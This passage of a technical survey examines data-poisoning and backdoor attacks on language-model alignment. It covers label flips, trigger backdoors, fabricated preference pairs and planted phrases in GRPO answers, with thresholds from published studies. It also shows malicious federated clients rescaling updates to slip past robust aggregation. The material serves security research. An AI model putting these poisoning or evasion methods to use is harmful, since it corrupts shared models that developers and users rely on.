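The amount of honest data on a topic helps explain why studies appear to disagree about label poisoning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* reports the argument that it can be largely ineffective in federated learning, because averaging dilutes the false signal. Popular topics have plenty of honest data to dilute it, but rare topics do not. The best attacks that Wu, Wang and colleagues tried on pooled data came close to a 100% success rate with only 0.3% of the pairs flipped, so the overall flip rate cannot be all that matters.

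### From reward to policy

The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by the exponential of the reward margin divided by β. When the margin is the log-odds of p', the multiplier simplifies to

( p' / (1 − p') )^(1/β).

With β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the policy's odds are the square of the odds in the preference data. The table also shows β = 0.1, which Jiang and colleagues use in their experiments.

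| Training data | Share for A | Reward margin | Multiplier, β = 0.5 | Multiplier, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 1.39 | 16 | about 1,000,000 |
| 20% random flips | 0.68 | 0.75 | 4.5 | about 1,900 |
| Rare topic, two attackers | 0.32 | −0.77 | 0.21 | about 0.0004 |

If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, then with β = 0.5 the clean policy picks A over B 94% of the time. Random flips reduce that to 82%, and the targeted attack on the rare topic reduces it to 18%. With β = 0.1, the policy picks A more than 99.9% of the time with or without random flips, but the targeted attack makes it pick B almost every time.

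A reference model that strongly favours A can offset some of this effect. If it favours A by 5 to 1 and β is 0.5, the policy trained on the reversed reward still favours A, but only by about 1.07 to 1. With β = 0.1, the false reward far outweighs the same reference preference.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. Kusaka and colleagues also note that an attacker can only reach policies that are optimal under some reward the reward model can represent. Using a separate reward model adds further uncertainty. Yang and colleagues say that the error in the reward alone does not guarantee anything about the final policy, because the result also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of policy.

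FedBis puts a selector, designed by Wu and colleagues, between the judgements and the policy. The selector labels each generated pair with whichever letter it gives the higher probability. A selector that gives A a probability of 0.68 therefore produces the same label as one that gives A 0.80, and the damage from random flips disappears. But a selector that gives A only 0.32 labels the pair for B every time. If it does so for the whole topic, the server trains the language model on unanimous false labels. DPO has no finite optimal margin when the labels are unanimous, so it keeps widening the margin until training stops.

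### How hard one flipped pair pulls

The DPO gradient shows how a false label acts during training. Let h be the margin that the policy currently assigns to an honest pair, in implied reward. The pair's gradient is

−β σ(−h) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ),

where ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Jiang and colleagues print σ(h) instead of σ(−h) in their version of the formula, which would make the weight grow as the policy learns the pair. Their own description of it, large before the policy separates the answers and zero afterwards, matches σ(−h).

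Flipping a preference pair's label reverses the direction of its gradient and changes the gradient's weight from σ(−h) to σ(h), where h is the reward margin in favor of the honestly preferred response. When h = 2, an honest pair has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped pair 0.88, so one flipped pair has as much weight as about 7.4 honest ones.

That may look like a separate danger on top of the flip-rate formula, but it is how the formula comes about. Training settles where the pulls balance:

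p' · σ(−h) = (1 − p') · σ(h),

which holds exactly when σ(h) = p'. A small number of contradicting pairs needs a strong pull to hold the margin at the right place, and this is just as true when the contradiction is honest.

The weights do matter for timing. Suppose a malicious client behaves honestly until the shared model has learned the clean margin of 1.39, then submits flipped pairs. Each flipped pair then has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for an honest pair that favours A. Honest clients would pull the model back if training continued for more rounds, so an attacker who can guess when training will end has a reason to wait until shortly before then.

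Changing the loss does not necessarily remove the influence of preference pairs with flipped labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that under Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy preferences, a flipped pair's influence does not fade to zero even as the policy's margin against the false label grows without limit.

### Why an attacker can plan ahead

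The two weights always add up to 1, and this has a useful consequence for an attacker. Yang and colleagues work it out for *log-linear* policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Training changes only the weights of the sum. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one. The honest gradient is −βσ(−h)v, the flipped gradient is βσ(h)v, and the change caused by the flip is

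βσ(h)v + βσ(−h)v = βv.

The margin has dropped out. One flip shifts the gradient by the same amount whether the policy is untrained, half-trained or finished.

An attacker with access to the features can therefore calculate the effect of every possible label flip before training begins. To steer the model to a chosen policy, the attacker computes the gradient g that the clean loss would have at that policy, then looks for flips that shift the gradient by a total of −g. Flipping those labels makes the total gradient zero at the chosen policy, so training stops there. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and a suitable set may not exist. Yang and colleagues developed approximate methods and tested them on pooled data.

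They also prove a minimum. Each answer's features form a vector of length at most 1, so v has length at most 2, and the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If g has length 3 and β is 0.1, that means at least 15. Yang and colleagues conclude that a smaller β makes each flip weaker and may force the attacker to flip more labels to cancel a given g. As protection this is worth less than it sounds. Apart from a regularisation term, g is itself a sum of gradients that each contain a factor of β, so a smaller β shrinks both sides of the fraction.

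To bound how far the finished model moves, Yang and colleagues divide the gradient shift by the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. In their analysis, a leftover gradient of size e moves the solution by at most e/m, where m is the smallest curvature in any direction. Their paper on robust DPO uses a ratio of the same form to bound how far an attack can push the parameters at any point in training, and from that how far it can push the policy.

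Each preference pair adds curvature β²σ(h)σ(−h) to the loss along its own v and none at right angles to it. The loss is almost flat in a direction that few pairs cover, so a small push can move the model a long way in that direction. This is another reason the rare topic is vulnerable, provided its features differ from those of common topics.

If they do not differ, the attack may be easier for another reason. Kusaka and colleagues study reward models that multiply n fixed features by n trainable weights. The labels affect such a model only through n sums, one for each feature, which means that many different sets of flipped labels produce exactly the same reward. For example, flipping four pairs with a feature difference of v has the same effect as flipping one pair with a difference of 4v. An attacker can therefore start from any successful set of flips and search for an equivalent set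 with fewer flips. This search removes the most flips when the dataset has far more pairs than the model has features, as is usual.

Both analyses assume the attacker has access to all the labelled pairs, which fits someone who has broken into a central database. A single federated client can search only its own pairs and would have to guess the clean gradient from the shared models it receives. However, it can fabricate pairs with any feature difference it wants.

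Neural networks weaken the result further. In a general policy the flip still changes the gradient by β( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ), but both gradients now depend on the parameters, so an attacker's calculation for one setting of the model becomes outdated as training continues. Even if the attacker makes the gradient zero at a chosen policy, training may not reach that policy, because a neural network's loss can have many stationary points. This weaker result applies to FedDPO, which trains adapters inside a neural network. A reward model that trains only its last layer keeps the constant shift, though only for the reward.

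### Averaging is not pooling

The flip-rate formula treats the clients' data as one pool. FedAvg is exactly equivalent to this only when every client takes part, takes a single plain gradient step on all of its data, and truthfully reports the size of its dataset. The weighted average of the clients' steps then equals the step computed on the pooled data.

With several local steps the two come apart. Go back to the ten clients and reduce the model to one number, the margin h on the rare topic. If a share q of a client's pairs on the topic favour A, its pull on the margin is proportional to q − σ(h), and also to the number of such pairs it has. The second factor gives the attackers, with 50 pairs each, their advantage over honest clients with 3. But if every client trains until it reaches its own optimum, the number of pairs no longer matters. Honest clients arrive at a margin of 1.39 and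 attackers at −1.39. (This is an idealisation, since nobody with 3 pairs can split them 80 to 20.) The clients have equal weights, so the average margin is

0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.83,

which corresponds to a share of 0.70 for A. Pooling predicted 0.32 and a reversal.

The attackers can respond by labelling all of their pairs in favour of B. Their local optimum is then infinitely far away, so every extra local step lowers the margin they send. Once that margin drops below about −5.5, the average turns negative and B wins. Honest clients whose 3 pairs all agree would overshoot in the opposite direction, so the outcome depends on the number of local steps and the learning rate. FedDPO clients take 10 steps per round, which is between the two extremes.

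Client sampling makes the amount of poisoning vary from round to round. If the server picks five of the ten clients at random in each round, 22% of rounds include neither attacker, 56% include one and 22% include both. The attackers' share of the pairs on the topic in those rounds is 0%, 81% and 92%, respectively. The margin therefore rises and falls during training, and the clients sampled in the last few rounds can decide which answer ends up ahead.

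LoRA adapters add a smaller discrepancy if the server averages their two matrices separately, because the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. The combined model can then contain cross-terms, which multiply an attacker's matrix by an honest client's and which neither client trained.

The hardest gap to close is what counts as a "comparable" pair. Two clients will rarely hold the same prompt with the same two answers, so this depends on how the network generalises. A language model might treat questions about vaccines as part of a broad category of medical questions, on which honest clients have thousands of pairs that would dilute the false ones. Or the false preference might spread from vaccines to other medicines. The formulas work with any value of ε, but an attacker or an operator can find the value for a given network only by training it.

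## How much poisoned preference data does it take when the data are pooled?

Several groups have trained models on pooled preference data containing false pairs and measured the effect. In the successful attacks, false pairs made up between 0.3% and 25% of the data. Differences in the attacker's goal and freedom to choose which pairs to falsify explain much of this range. None of these experiments had clients or a server, so applying their figures to a federated system requires converting shares of data into numbers of clients.

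### The first experiments

In a 2023 preprint, Wang and colleagues introduced RankPoison, an attack that flips preference labels so that a model learns to prefer longer answers. Kusaka and colleagues later used it to flip 5% of the labels in two datasets and trained models on them with DPO. On HH-RLHF, LLaMA-2-7B's answers were 108% longer on average than those of the same model trained on clean labels, and LLaMA-2-13B's were 163% longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 74,000 comparisons about safety, the increases were 29% and 25%. The size of the effect therefore depends on more than the flip rate.

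In 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues reported near-perfect success after flipping 0.3% of the labels in a smaller version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons, or about 90 labels. They attacked a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, aiming to promote or demote a single answer. To make the task hard, they promoted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. Their attack flipped the labels of the pairs whose answers most resembled the target.

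They attribute the result to the dataset, which has few prompts and many identical answers, so ninety flips could cover a large part of the comparisons relevant to the target. Computing costs limited them to one run, so the figure has no error range. They also trained a language model against the poisoned reward model. Without an attack, the language model gave a randomly picked target answer less than 1% of the time. It gave the target answer 93% of the time after 1% of the labels were flipped, and 99% after 5% were flipped.

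The same methods worked less well in other settings. On Amazon product reviews, flipping 1% of the labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and full success required flipping 5%. In two of three simulated robot tasks, even flipping 10% promoted the target barely more than half the time.

An attacker can also add pairs instead of flipping existing ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. They used another model, PaLM 2, to write answers containing the mention, then added pairs in which those answers were preferred. They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 349,000 comparisons from Reddit, and 2,000 (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which has 44,000.

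The reward model, a FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters, ranked about 72% of ordinary HH-RLHF pairs correctly with or without poisoned data, so an operator who checked only the usual test accuracy would not have noticed the attack. But 88% of the time, the poisoned model ranked the planted answer above the one people had originally preferred, compared with 22% for a clean model.

A second FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters then learned from this reward model by best-of-N training. It wrote 32 answers to each prompt, trained on the highest-scoring one, and repeated this for three rounds. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. For favourable mentions on HH-RLHF, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the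 question, which would reveal the attack. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

These numbers also reflect poisoning of the language model itself, which trained directly on the preferred answers before the reward stage. Planted answers made up 5.1% of that data for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF. This matters because best-of-N can only reward answers that the model already writes. In these experiments, the attack always succeeded if more than 5.3% of the language model's answers before the reward stage mentioned the target as the attacker wanted. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for targets that a clean model already mentions often.

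PoisonBench (Fu et al., 2024, preprint) tested poisoning attacks on 21 language models and found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect. The curve is smooth, so it gives an operator no threshold below which false preference pairs are harmless.

### The 0.5% figure for DPO

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, AAAI 2025) contains the most quoted comparison of DPO with PPO. It reports that poisoning a model trained with DPO takes as little as 0.5% of the data, while methods based on PPO require at least 4%. Both figures are for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the end of a prompt and flips the label so that the harmful answer is marked as preferred. If the attack works, the trigger produces harmful answers on any topic.

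The 0.5% figure also depends on choosing the pairs carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on 42,537 clean harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. They then ranked all pairs by the margin by which this model scored the human-preferred response above the rejected one. They poisoned the pairs with the largest margins, about 212 pairs for a share of 0.5%.

Two measures show the effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5, and a clean reward model scored the difference between answers with and without the trigger. For Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data, the results were:

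| Share poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, top-ranked pairs | Reward difference, random pairs | Reward difference, top-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

On GPT-4's scale, poisoning the top-ranked 0.5% of pairs did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%, but on the other measure it did somewhat less. The number of training passes also mattered. After two passes, GPT-4 rated the 0.5% attack at 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. Mistral 7B was harder to poison at this level. After five passes, its reward difference was 1.62 with the top-ranked 0.5% of pairs and 4.57 with 1%. The effect therefore begins at roughly 0.5%, or a little higher for some models.

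Without a trigger, the attack was far weaker. On Mistral 7B, flipping the top-ranked 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Pathmanathan and colleagues call an attack on that scale impractical. An annotator who can change labels but not prompts therefore needs to poison much more data than the headline figure suggests, at least to make the model harmful in general.

When the poisoned pairs were random, DPO needed 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, about the same as the 4% Rando and Tramèr had found for PPO in earlier experiments. The methods differ in how much an attacker gains by choosing which pairs to poison. In the PPO experiments, picking the pairs with the largest difference in reward did not help. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the separate reward model makes PPO less sensitive to the choice of pairs, but they did not test this.

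Systems with a reward model are not safe below 4% either. Wu, Wang and colleagues made a language model choose one particular answer by poisoning only 1% of the labels. The percentage is lower because promoting one answer is easier than making a model harmful on every topic.

The log-linear policies of the previous section suggest why ranking by margin works so well against DPO. In such a policy the margin of a pair is

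h = β v · (θ − θ_ref),

where v is the difference between the features of the two answers and θ − θ_ref is the change in the parameters since the start of training. A large margin means that v is long and points in the direction in which clean training moved the model. Flipping the pair pushes the model straight back along that path. Random pairs point in many directions, and much of their push cancels out.

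### How many pairs an attacker has to add

Experiments show what particular attacks achieved, but a better attack might need less poisoned data. Theory can give a minimum, but it relies on simpler models. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of a target policy. They assume that the attacker knows everything, including the existing data, and can find two answers whose features differ by any desired amount in any direction. They also assume that rewards are linear in fixed features and that policies are log-linear.

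For RLHF with a KL penalty, their bounds depend on β and on the gap between the target and the reference policy. For DPO they depend on the squared lengths of the two policies' parameter vectors and on the size of the existing dataset. A short calculation with their DPO loss shows how distance and dataset size enter. The loss is a sum over all pairs plus a term (λ/2) · D², where D is the distance between the trained parameters and those of the reference model. If training stops at the target, the loss must be flat there, including along the line back to the reference. This requires

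Σ h_i / (1 + e^(h_i)) = λD²,

where h_i is the margin that the target policy gives to pair i.

No pair can contribute more than 0.278 to the left side, because h / (1 + e^h) peaks at that value. With no honest data, the attacker therefore needs at least 3.6 · λD² pairs, and a target twice as far away requires four times as many. Honest pairs that contradict the target reduce the sum. If the target policy ranks an honest pair the wrong way by a margin of 1, that pair contributes −0.73, and the attacker needs at least 2.6 more fabricated pairs to offset it. The number of fabricated pairs needed thus grows in proportion to the amount of honest data that contradicts the target. Ordinary DPO has no λ term, so the attacker only needs enough pairs to offset the honest data.

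Nika and colleagues' results also suggest that the farther the target lies from the reference policy, the more strongly DPO stays near the reference under attack, compared with RLHF. This seems to contradict the finding that DPO is easier to poison, but that finding comes from measuring a trigger attack on neural networks, while Nika and colleagues derive a bound for attackers who add ideal pairs to reach an exact policy. The two results don't give a general ranking of DPO and RLHF.

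### The cheapest set of flips

In their AAAI 2026 paper, Kusaka and colleagues trim a working attack to fewer flips that produce the same reward. They assume that the attacker can set the probability of each label, so that changing a label halfway counts as half a flip, and that the victim reaches the exact optimum of the expected loss. With fixed features, the search for fewer flips becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

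Their lower bound uses the fact that a reward model with n features can respond to label changes in at most n independent ways. Take the changes made by the original attack and remove everything to which the model cannot respond. If u_i is what remains for pair i, then the attack costs at least

Σ u_i² / max |u_i|

flips. Suppose that 0.1 remains on each of 1,000 pairs and nothing on the others. The sum is 10, the maximum is 0.1, and the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

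In tests on random data, attacks could use less poisoned data once there were about five times as many preference pairs as features. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the amount of poisoned data an attack needs. The guarantee is much weaker if training can also change the features, as it does in a full language model.

In tests on real language models, they applied the method to RankPoison's 5% of flips. On HH-RLHF, it cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%, which lowers the poisoned share to about 3.5% at best. But the attack also weakened, lengthening answers by 27% instead of 55% with the small model Phi-3.5-mini and by 127% instead of 163% with LLaMA-2-13B. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method cut the flips by 8% to 13% and mostly kept the effect. These modest reductions do not change the order of magnitude of the poisoned share.

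### When no set of flips is enough

Yang and colleagues published their attack in May 2026 along with a *certificate* that an attack with a given number of flips cannot succeed. The certificate applies to log-linear DPO with a fixed dataset. As before, g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, and the shifts from the flips have to cancel it.

Let B be the length of the largest single shift and let μ, the *coherence*, measure how nearly parallel the two most similar shifts are, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. If

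(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² ( K + μK(K − 1) ),

then no choice of K or fewer flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero. The right side is the greatest squared length that K shifts can reach together. Each contributes at most B² by itself, and each of the K(K − 1) cross terms adds at most μB².

For g of length 3, β = 0.1 and ε = 0, the simpler bound in the previous section gave a minimum of 15 flips. Since B is at most 2β, or 0.2, the new condition gives the same minimum if μ is 1. If μ is only 0.2, the minimum rises to 32, because flips that push in different directions add up slowly.

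This makes the certificate weakest where it would be most useful. Coherence depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate pushes it towards 1, and the dataset in which 90 flips sufficed was full of duplicates. A second certificate replaces coherence with the spectral norm, which measures how far the shifts can reinforce one another overall. Each certificate also covers only one target policy, and an attacker may accept a different one.

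Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on small subsets of SHP. In one test with 50 pairs, they planted a solution of seven label flips (14% of the pairs), and both of their search methods found all seven. A policy retrained on the flipped labels was at a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the target. Because the solution was planted, the tests confirm that the search works but provide little evidence of how often a real dataset contains such a solution.

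Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B models trained with a smaller β were easier to poison with trigger attacks, since they could move further from the reference model. In the theory, by contrast, a smaller β weakens each flip.

### From shares of data to numbers of clients

Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that 70 annotators produced the full dataset behind their safety experiment, so four dishonest ones could have poisoned almost 6% of it. Similarly, if all clients hold equal amounts of data, the poisoned share of all data is a · f, where a is the share of clients that are malicious and f is the fraction of each malicious client's pairs that is false. With f = 1, poisoning 0.5% of the data takes one malicious client in 200.

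| Attack on pooled data | Poisoned share | Malicious clients out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Promote or demote one answer in a reward model (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1 |
| Trigger, top-ranked pairs, DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% | 1 |
| Mention a target, SHP (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 1% | 2 |
| Trigger, random pairs, DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 4–5% | 8–10 |
| Mention a target, HH-RLHF (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 4.6% | 10 |
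| Longer answers (RankPoison, run by Kusaka and colleagues) | 5% | 10 |
| General harmfulness without a trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 25% | 50 |

Many federations are smaller than this or divide their data less evenly. With five clients, as in the FedDPO experiments, one malicious client would hold 20% of the data, enough for every attack in the table except the last. The busiest person in the FedBis summarization data has 14%, which would also be enough for those attacks.

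The table also understates the number of malicious clients needed, because it assumes that each can choose from the whole dataset. Suppose that the 42,537 pairs of the DPO experiment are split at random among 200 clients. Each client has about 213 pairs, of which only about one is in the top-ranked 0.5% of the dataset. A client that adds triggers to all its pairs and flips them poisons 0.5% of the data, but randomly chosen pairs had no visible effect at that level. Ten clients together have about 2,130 pairs and could poison the best tenth of them. But eight to ten clients could also reach the threshold for random pairs by poisoning all their data. When the attack flips existing pairs, careful selection therefore reduces the number of labels to flip but hardly reduces the number of clients needed.

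Fabrication has the opposite effect, and probably a stronger one. A client can write pairs with large margins instead of searching for them, which could bring the required share of poisoned data back towards one in 200. It can also put a trigger into its prompts. Annotators usually cannot, which is why Pathmanathan and colleagues consider trigger attacks less practical. The low numbers for these attacks are therefore more relevant to federated clients than to the annotators usually studied in this literature, while the 25% figure for label flips alone is less relevant to clients. The certificates of Yang and colleagues do not protect against fabricated pairs, since they cover only flips of pairs already in the dataset.

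A client cannot see the other clients' data, which makes the attack harder. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that success fell rather slowly as attackers knew less of the data, but they tested this only in robot simulations and Atari games. A client can partly compensate by ranking pairs with the shared model, which it receives whenever it takes part. An outsider would have to use a substitute model, and rankings transfer badly between models. The top-ranked 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and the top pairs for Llama 2 7B included almost none from either.

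A malicious client needs even less poisoned data because it controls its local training. The 0.5% attack grew stronger with every additional pass over the data, and a malicious client can make as many passes over its false pairs as it likes. If the server doesn't limit the size of updates, the client can instead scale up its update, which makes the poisoned share of the data irrelevant.

Client sampling can help or hinder an attack. If the server picks 10 of 200 clients per round, a lone attacker takes part in one round out of 20 on average and has a tenth of the weight in that round. Its average weight is still 0.5%, but many honest rounds pass between its turns. Those rounds can gradually weaken a false preference on a common topic, though they may do less against a backdoor.

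FedDPO clients can train the language model to write the answers they want, whereas FedBis clients can only train a selector that chooses among the model's answers. *Best-of-Venom* suggests that this limit makes it harder to promote something the model rarely mentions, since the selector cannot choose an answer the model never produces. The limit gives less protection against a client that wants to suppress common answers, because the model produces many of them for the selector to reject.

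## What have experiments with malicious clients shown?

Apparently, no published experiment has tested malicious clients that flip or fabricate preference pairs in FedDPO, FedBis or RLHF with group scores. Jiang and Sarkar (2026) continue work on FedDPO in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, giving each client a private adapter on top of a shared model, but all five of their clients are honest. Jiang and colleagues know of no benchmark for distributed alignment.

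The closest evidence comes from experiments with malicious clients in systems that learn from clicks, rewards or example answers. Most of the attacks worked. How far a result applies to preference pairs depends mainly on what the client falsifies and how much honest data counteracts it.

### Reversed clicks in a search engine

Of the federated systems that researchers have attacked, federated online learning to rank is probably the closest to federated preference alignment. It trains a search engine's ranking model on clicks that stay with the users or institutions that made them. If a user clicks one result and skips another, the client treats this as a preference for the clicked result. The client updates the ranker on these inferred pairs, and the server averages the clients' rankers with FedAvg.

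Wang and Zuccon (2023) published the first systematic study of such attacks, *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*. They simulated ten clients, one to four of them malicious. In each of 10,000 rounds, every client made five searches and saw up to ten results per search. The four public datasets they used contain relevance grades but no clicks, so they generated clicks from the grades. Their "perfect" user always clicks the most relevant results and never the irrelevant ones. Their "informational" user browses widely, clicking 90% of the most relevant results and 40% of the irrelevant ones. Malicious clients reverse the perfect user's behaviour.

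The ranker got worse as the number of malicious clients grew. Two malicious clients out of ten did significant damage when honest users clicked noisily, but it took more than two when honest users clicked perfectly. The informational users' ranker degraded most.

A rough calculation with two results, graded 3 and 2 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 4, shows why. A perfect user clicks only the better result 48% of the time and only the worse one 8% of the time, a lead of 40 points for the better result. For an informational user the figures are 24% and 14%, a lead of 10 points. A malicious client gives the worse result a lead of 20 points. Malicious clients therefore reverse the comparison once they exceed one third of all clients if the honest users are informational, or two thirds if the honest users are perfect. The calculation ignores the order of the results and the fact that some users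 stop after a click. It agrees with the earlier formula for preference pairs, in which attackers need a smaller share when honest judgements are more evenly split.

Wang and Zuccon also tried four robust aggregation rules, which discard updates that differ from the rest or limit their influence. Krum generally helped against reversed clicks when at least two clients were malicious. With only one malicious client, it usually made search quality worse than using no defence. The rules worked least well for informational users, whose honest updates already varied a lot. For these users, the median didn't help against three or four attackers. Some rules also made the ranker worse when there was no attack. The paper's results section lists these as Krum and the median, but its summary lists Krum and the trimmed mean.

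Malicious clients that edited their models had mixed success. Adding a small, calculated amount of noise did less harm than reversing clicks in all but one case. An attack that Fang and colleagues designed to defeat particular aggregation rules did more harm. In the cases with three or four malicious clients, being able to see the honest clients' updates made little difference.

These results support the basic mechanism, in which false comparisons from a minority of clients pass through FedAvg and change the shared ranking. They are weaker evidence of how many clients an attack on a language model would need, mainly because the clients' queries overlapped so much. Ten clients made 500,000 searches in total, and one of the main datasets has only 10,000 queries, so each query came up at least 50 times on average. Honest clients had many chances to outvote the attackers on every query, whereas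 a chatbot's rare topics may have almost no honest pairs. The malicious clients also had to choose among results that the ranker showed them, so they could flip preferences but not fabricate the items being compared. And they tried to make the ranker worse in general, which an operator can notice.

A smaller share of attackers may have no effect if they flip labels at random. *FedAttack* (2022) studied federated recommender systems in which malicious clients swapped the items a user liked with those the user did not. It found that when 1% of clients were malicious, these flips could even improve recommendations slightly. This fits the Bradley-Terry calculation, since randomly flipping 1% of labels shrinks every lead by only 2%. The paper's own attack, also called FedAttack, selects hard training examples instead, and did much more harm with few clients.

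### Poisoned rewards and policies

In federated reinforcement learning, each client practises a task in its own environment, updates a shared policy based on the rewards it receives, and sends the update to the server. FedRLHF has the same structure, except that the reward comes from a person's feedback. In either system, a malicious client can falsify the rewards or the experience it trains on, or edit the update it sends.

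*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) traces attacks on local rewards and environments to two papers by Ma and colleagues from 2023 and 2024. Later work has usually assumed stronger attackers. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), malicious clients can poison their experience or send random updates, and in the strongest version they know every other client's update and the server's aggregation rule. Zheng and Chen's attackers see only the shared policy, their own experience and their own past updates, which is close to what a malicious client in FedDPO would see.

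Their attack concentrates on the moments when the policy is undecided. A malicious client first practises the task honestly and computes the update that an honest client would send. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the situations in which the policy's choice among actions is close to random. With two actions, this means that neither has a probability above about 68%.
2. It computes a change that makes one fixed action more likely in those situations and adds it to the honest update.
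3. It rescales the result to the length of the honest update.
4. It clips every parameter to a narrow range around the client's own past updates.

The last two steps also matter for language models. A server that limits only the length of updates would not stop a malicious update of the same length as an honest one.

In a trial on a simulated moon landing, the attack reduced the final score by 148 points when it targeted about 5.7% of the situations. It reduced the score by 92 points when it targeted the same number of situations at random, and by 37 when it targeted every situation. The main experiments used three small control tasks and 30 clients, ten of them malicious. The table gives the loss in score for a single shared policy. Scores are comparable only within a task.

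| Aggregation rule | LunarLander | Acrobot | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −57 | 351 | 2 |
| FedPG-BR, designed for reinforcement learning | 288 | 71 | 114 |
| Median | 434 | 285 | 43 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 313 | 6 |

The negative number means that the policy did better under attack than without it. Zheng and Chen also tested a defence that splits the clients into five groups, trains a policy in each and combines the policies' decisions. Across both set-ups, plain FedAvg lost the fewest points in five of six comparisons, although the other three rules are designed to resist attacks. The exact order is uncertain because each configuration was run only three times. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a robust rule will protect a policy better than averaging does.

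The advice to target moments when the policy is undecided may not carry over to preference pairs. The closest equivalent is a pair whose margin is near zero. But Yang and colleagues showed that in log-linear DPO, flipping the label on such a pair changes the training update no more than flipping any other, though a smaller change is enough to reverse the pair's ranking. The policies in these experiments are also tiny networks that choose among two to four actions, and the environment supplies a true score for judging them.

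### Correct answers that carry something extra

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that has a language model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In its decentralised form, there is no server, and participants send each other the answers as text instead of model updates. Each participant then computes the rewards itself and trains its own model on everyone's answers.

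This gives a malicious participant no way to lie about a reward. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that the participant can still hide something in an answer that deserves its reward. The rewards in their experiments depend on an answer's format and final result, but not on every sentence in between. In one attack, the malicious participant begins correct solutions to school mathematics problems with the phrase "All hail to the thief". In another, the working contains 2 + 2 = 5 but the final result is right.

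The attack works because GRPO gives the whole answer a single number, its advantage, and uses it to make every word in the answer more or less likely. The advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / s,

where r_i is the answer's reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Suppose that there are twelve answers, three of them from the malicious participant. If those three and three of the nine honest answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the others, then μ and s are both 0.5. Every correct answer has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1, so half of the answers that training reinforces contain the planted phrase. If all twelve are correct, no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The attack is therefore strongest on problems that honest models often get wrong.

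Blagoev and colleagues tested this on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, using four participants, one of them malicious. After about 40 training iterations, nearly all the honest models' answers contained the phrase. The false equation reached about 90%, and an attack that planted an unnecessary software library in programming answers reached just over 50%. A fourth attack used correct but very long answers and more than doubled the length of the honest models' output. Each result is an average over five runs. Blagoev and colleagues estimate that the attack should still work if only a fifth of the answers to a prompt are poisoned.

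They state that their defences stopped every attack except the one with long answers. Gensyn, where two of them work, reports weaker results in its summary, *Hail to the Thief*. One defence has each participant check whether its own model could plausibly have written an answer. It caught every planted phrase but only about 20% of the false equations. A language model acting as a judge blocked over 90% of both attacks on mathematics, but Gensyn could not get it to work for programming.

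The weakness also exists in preference learning, because a preference label applies to a whole answer. A malicious client can fabricate a pair in which the better answer contains a planted phrase and the worse one does not. The label is correct, and a person who read the pair would probably agree with it, but DPO would make the phrase more likely along with the rest of the preferred answer. A defence that checks only for wrong labels would miss such a pair even with access to the client's data.

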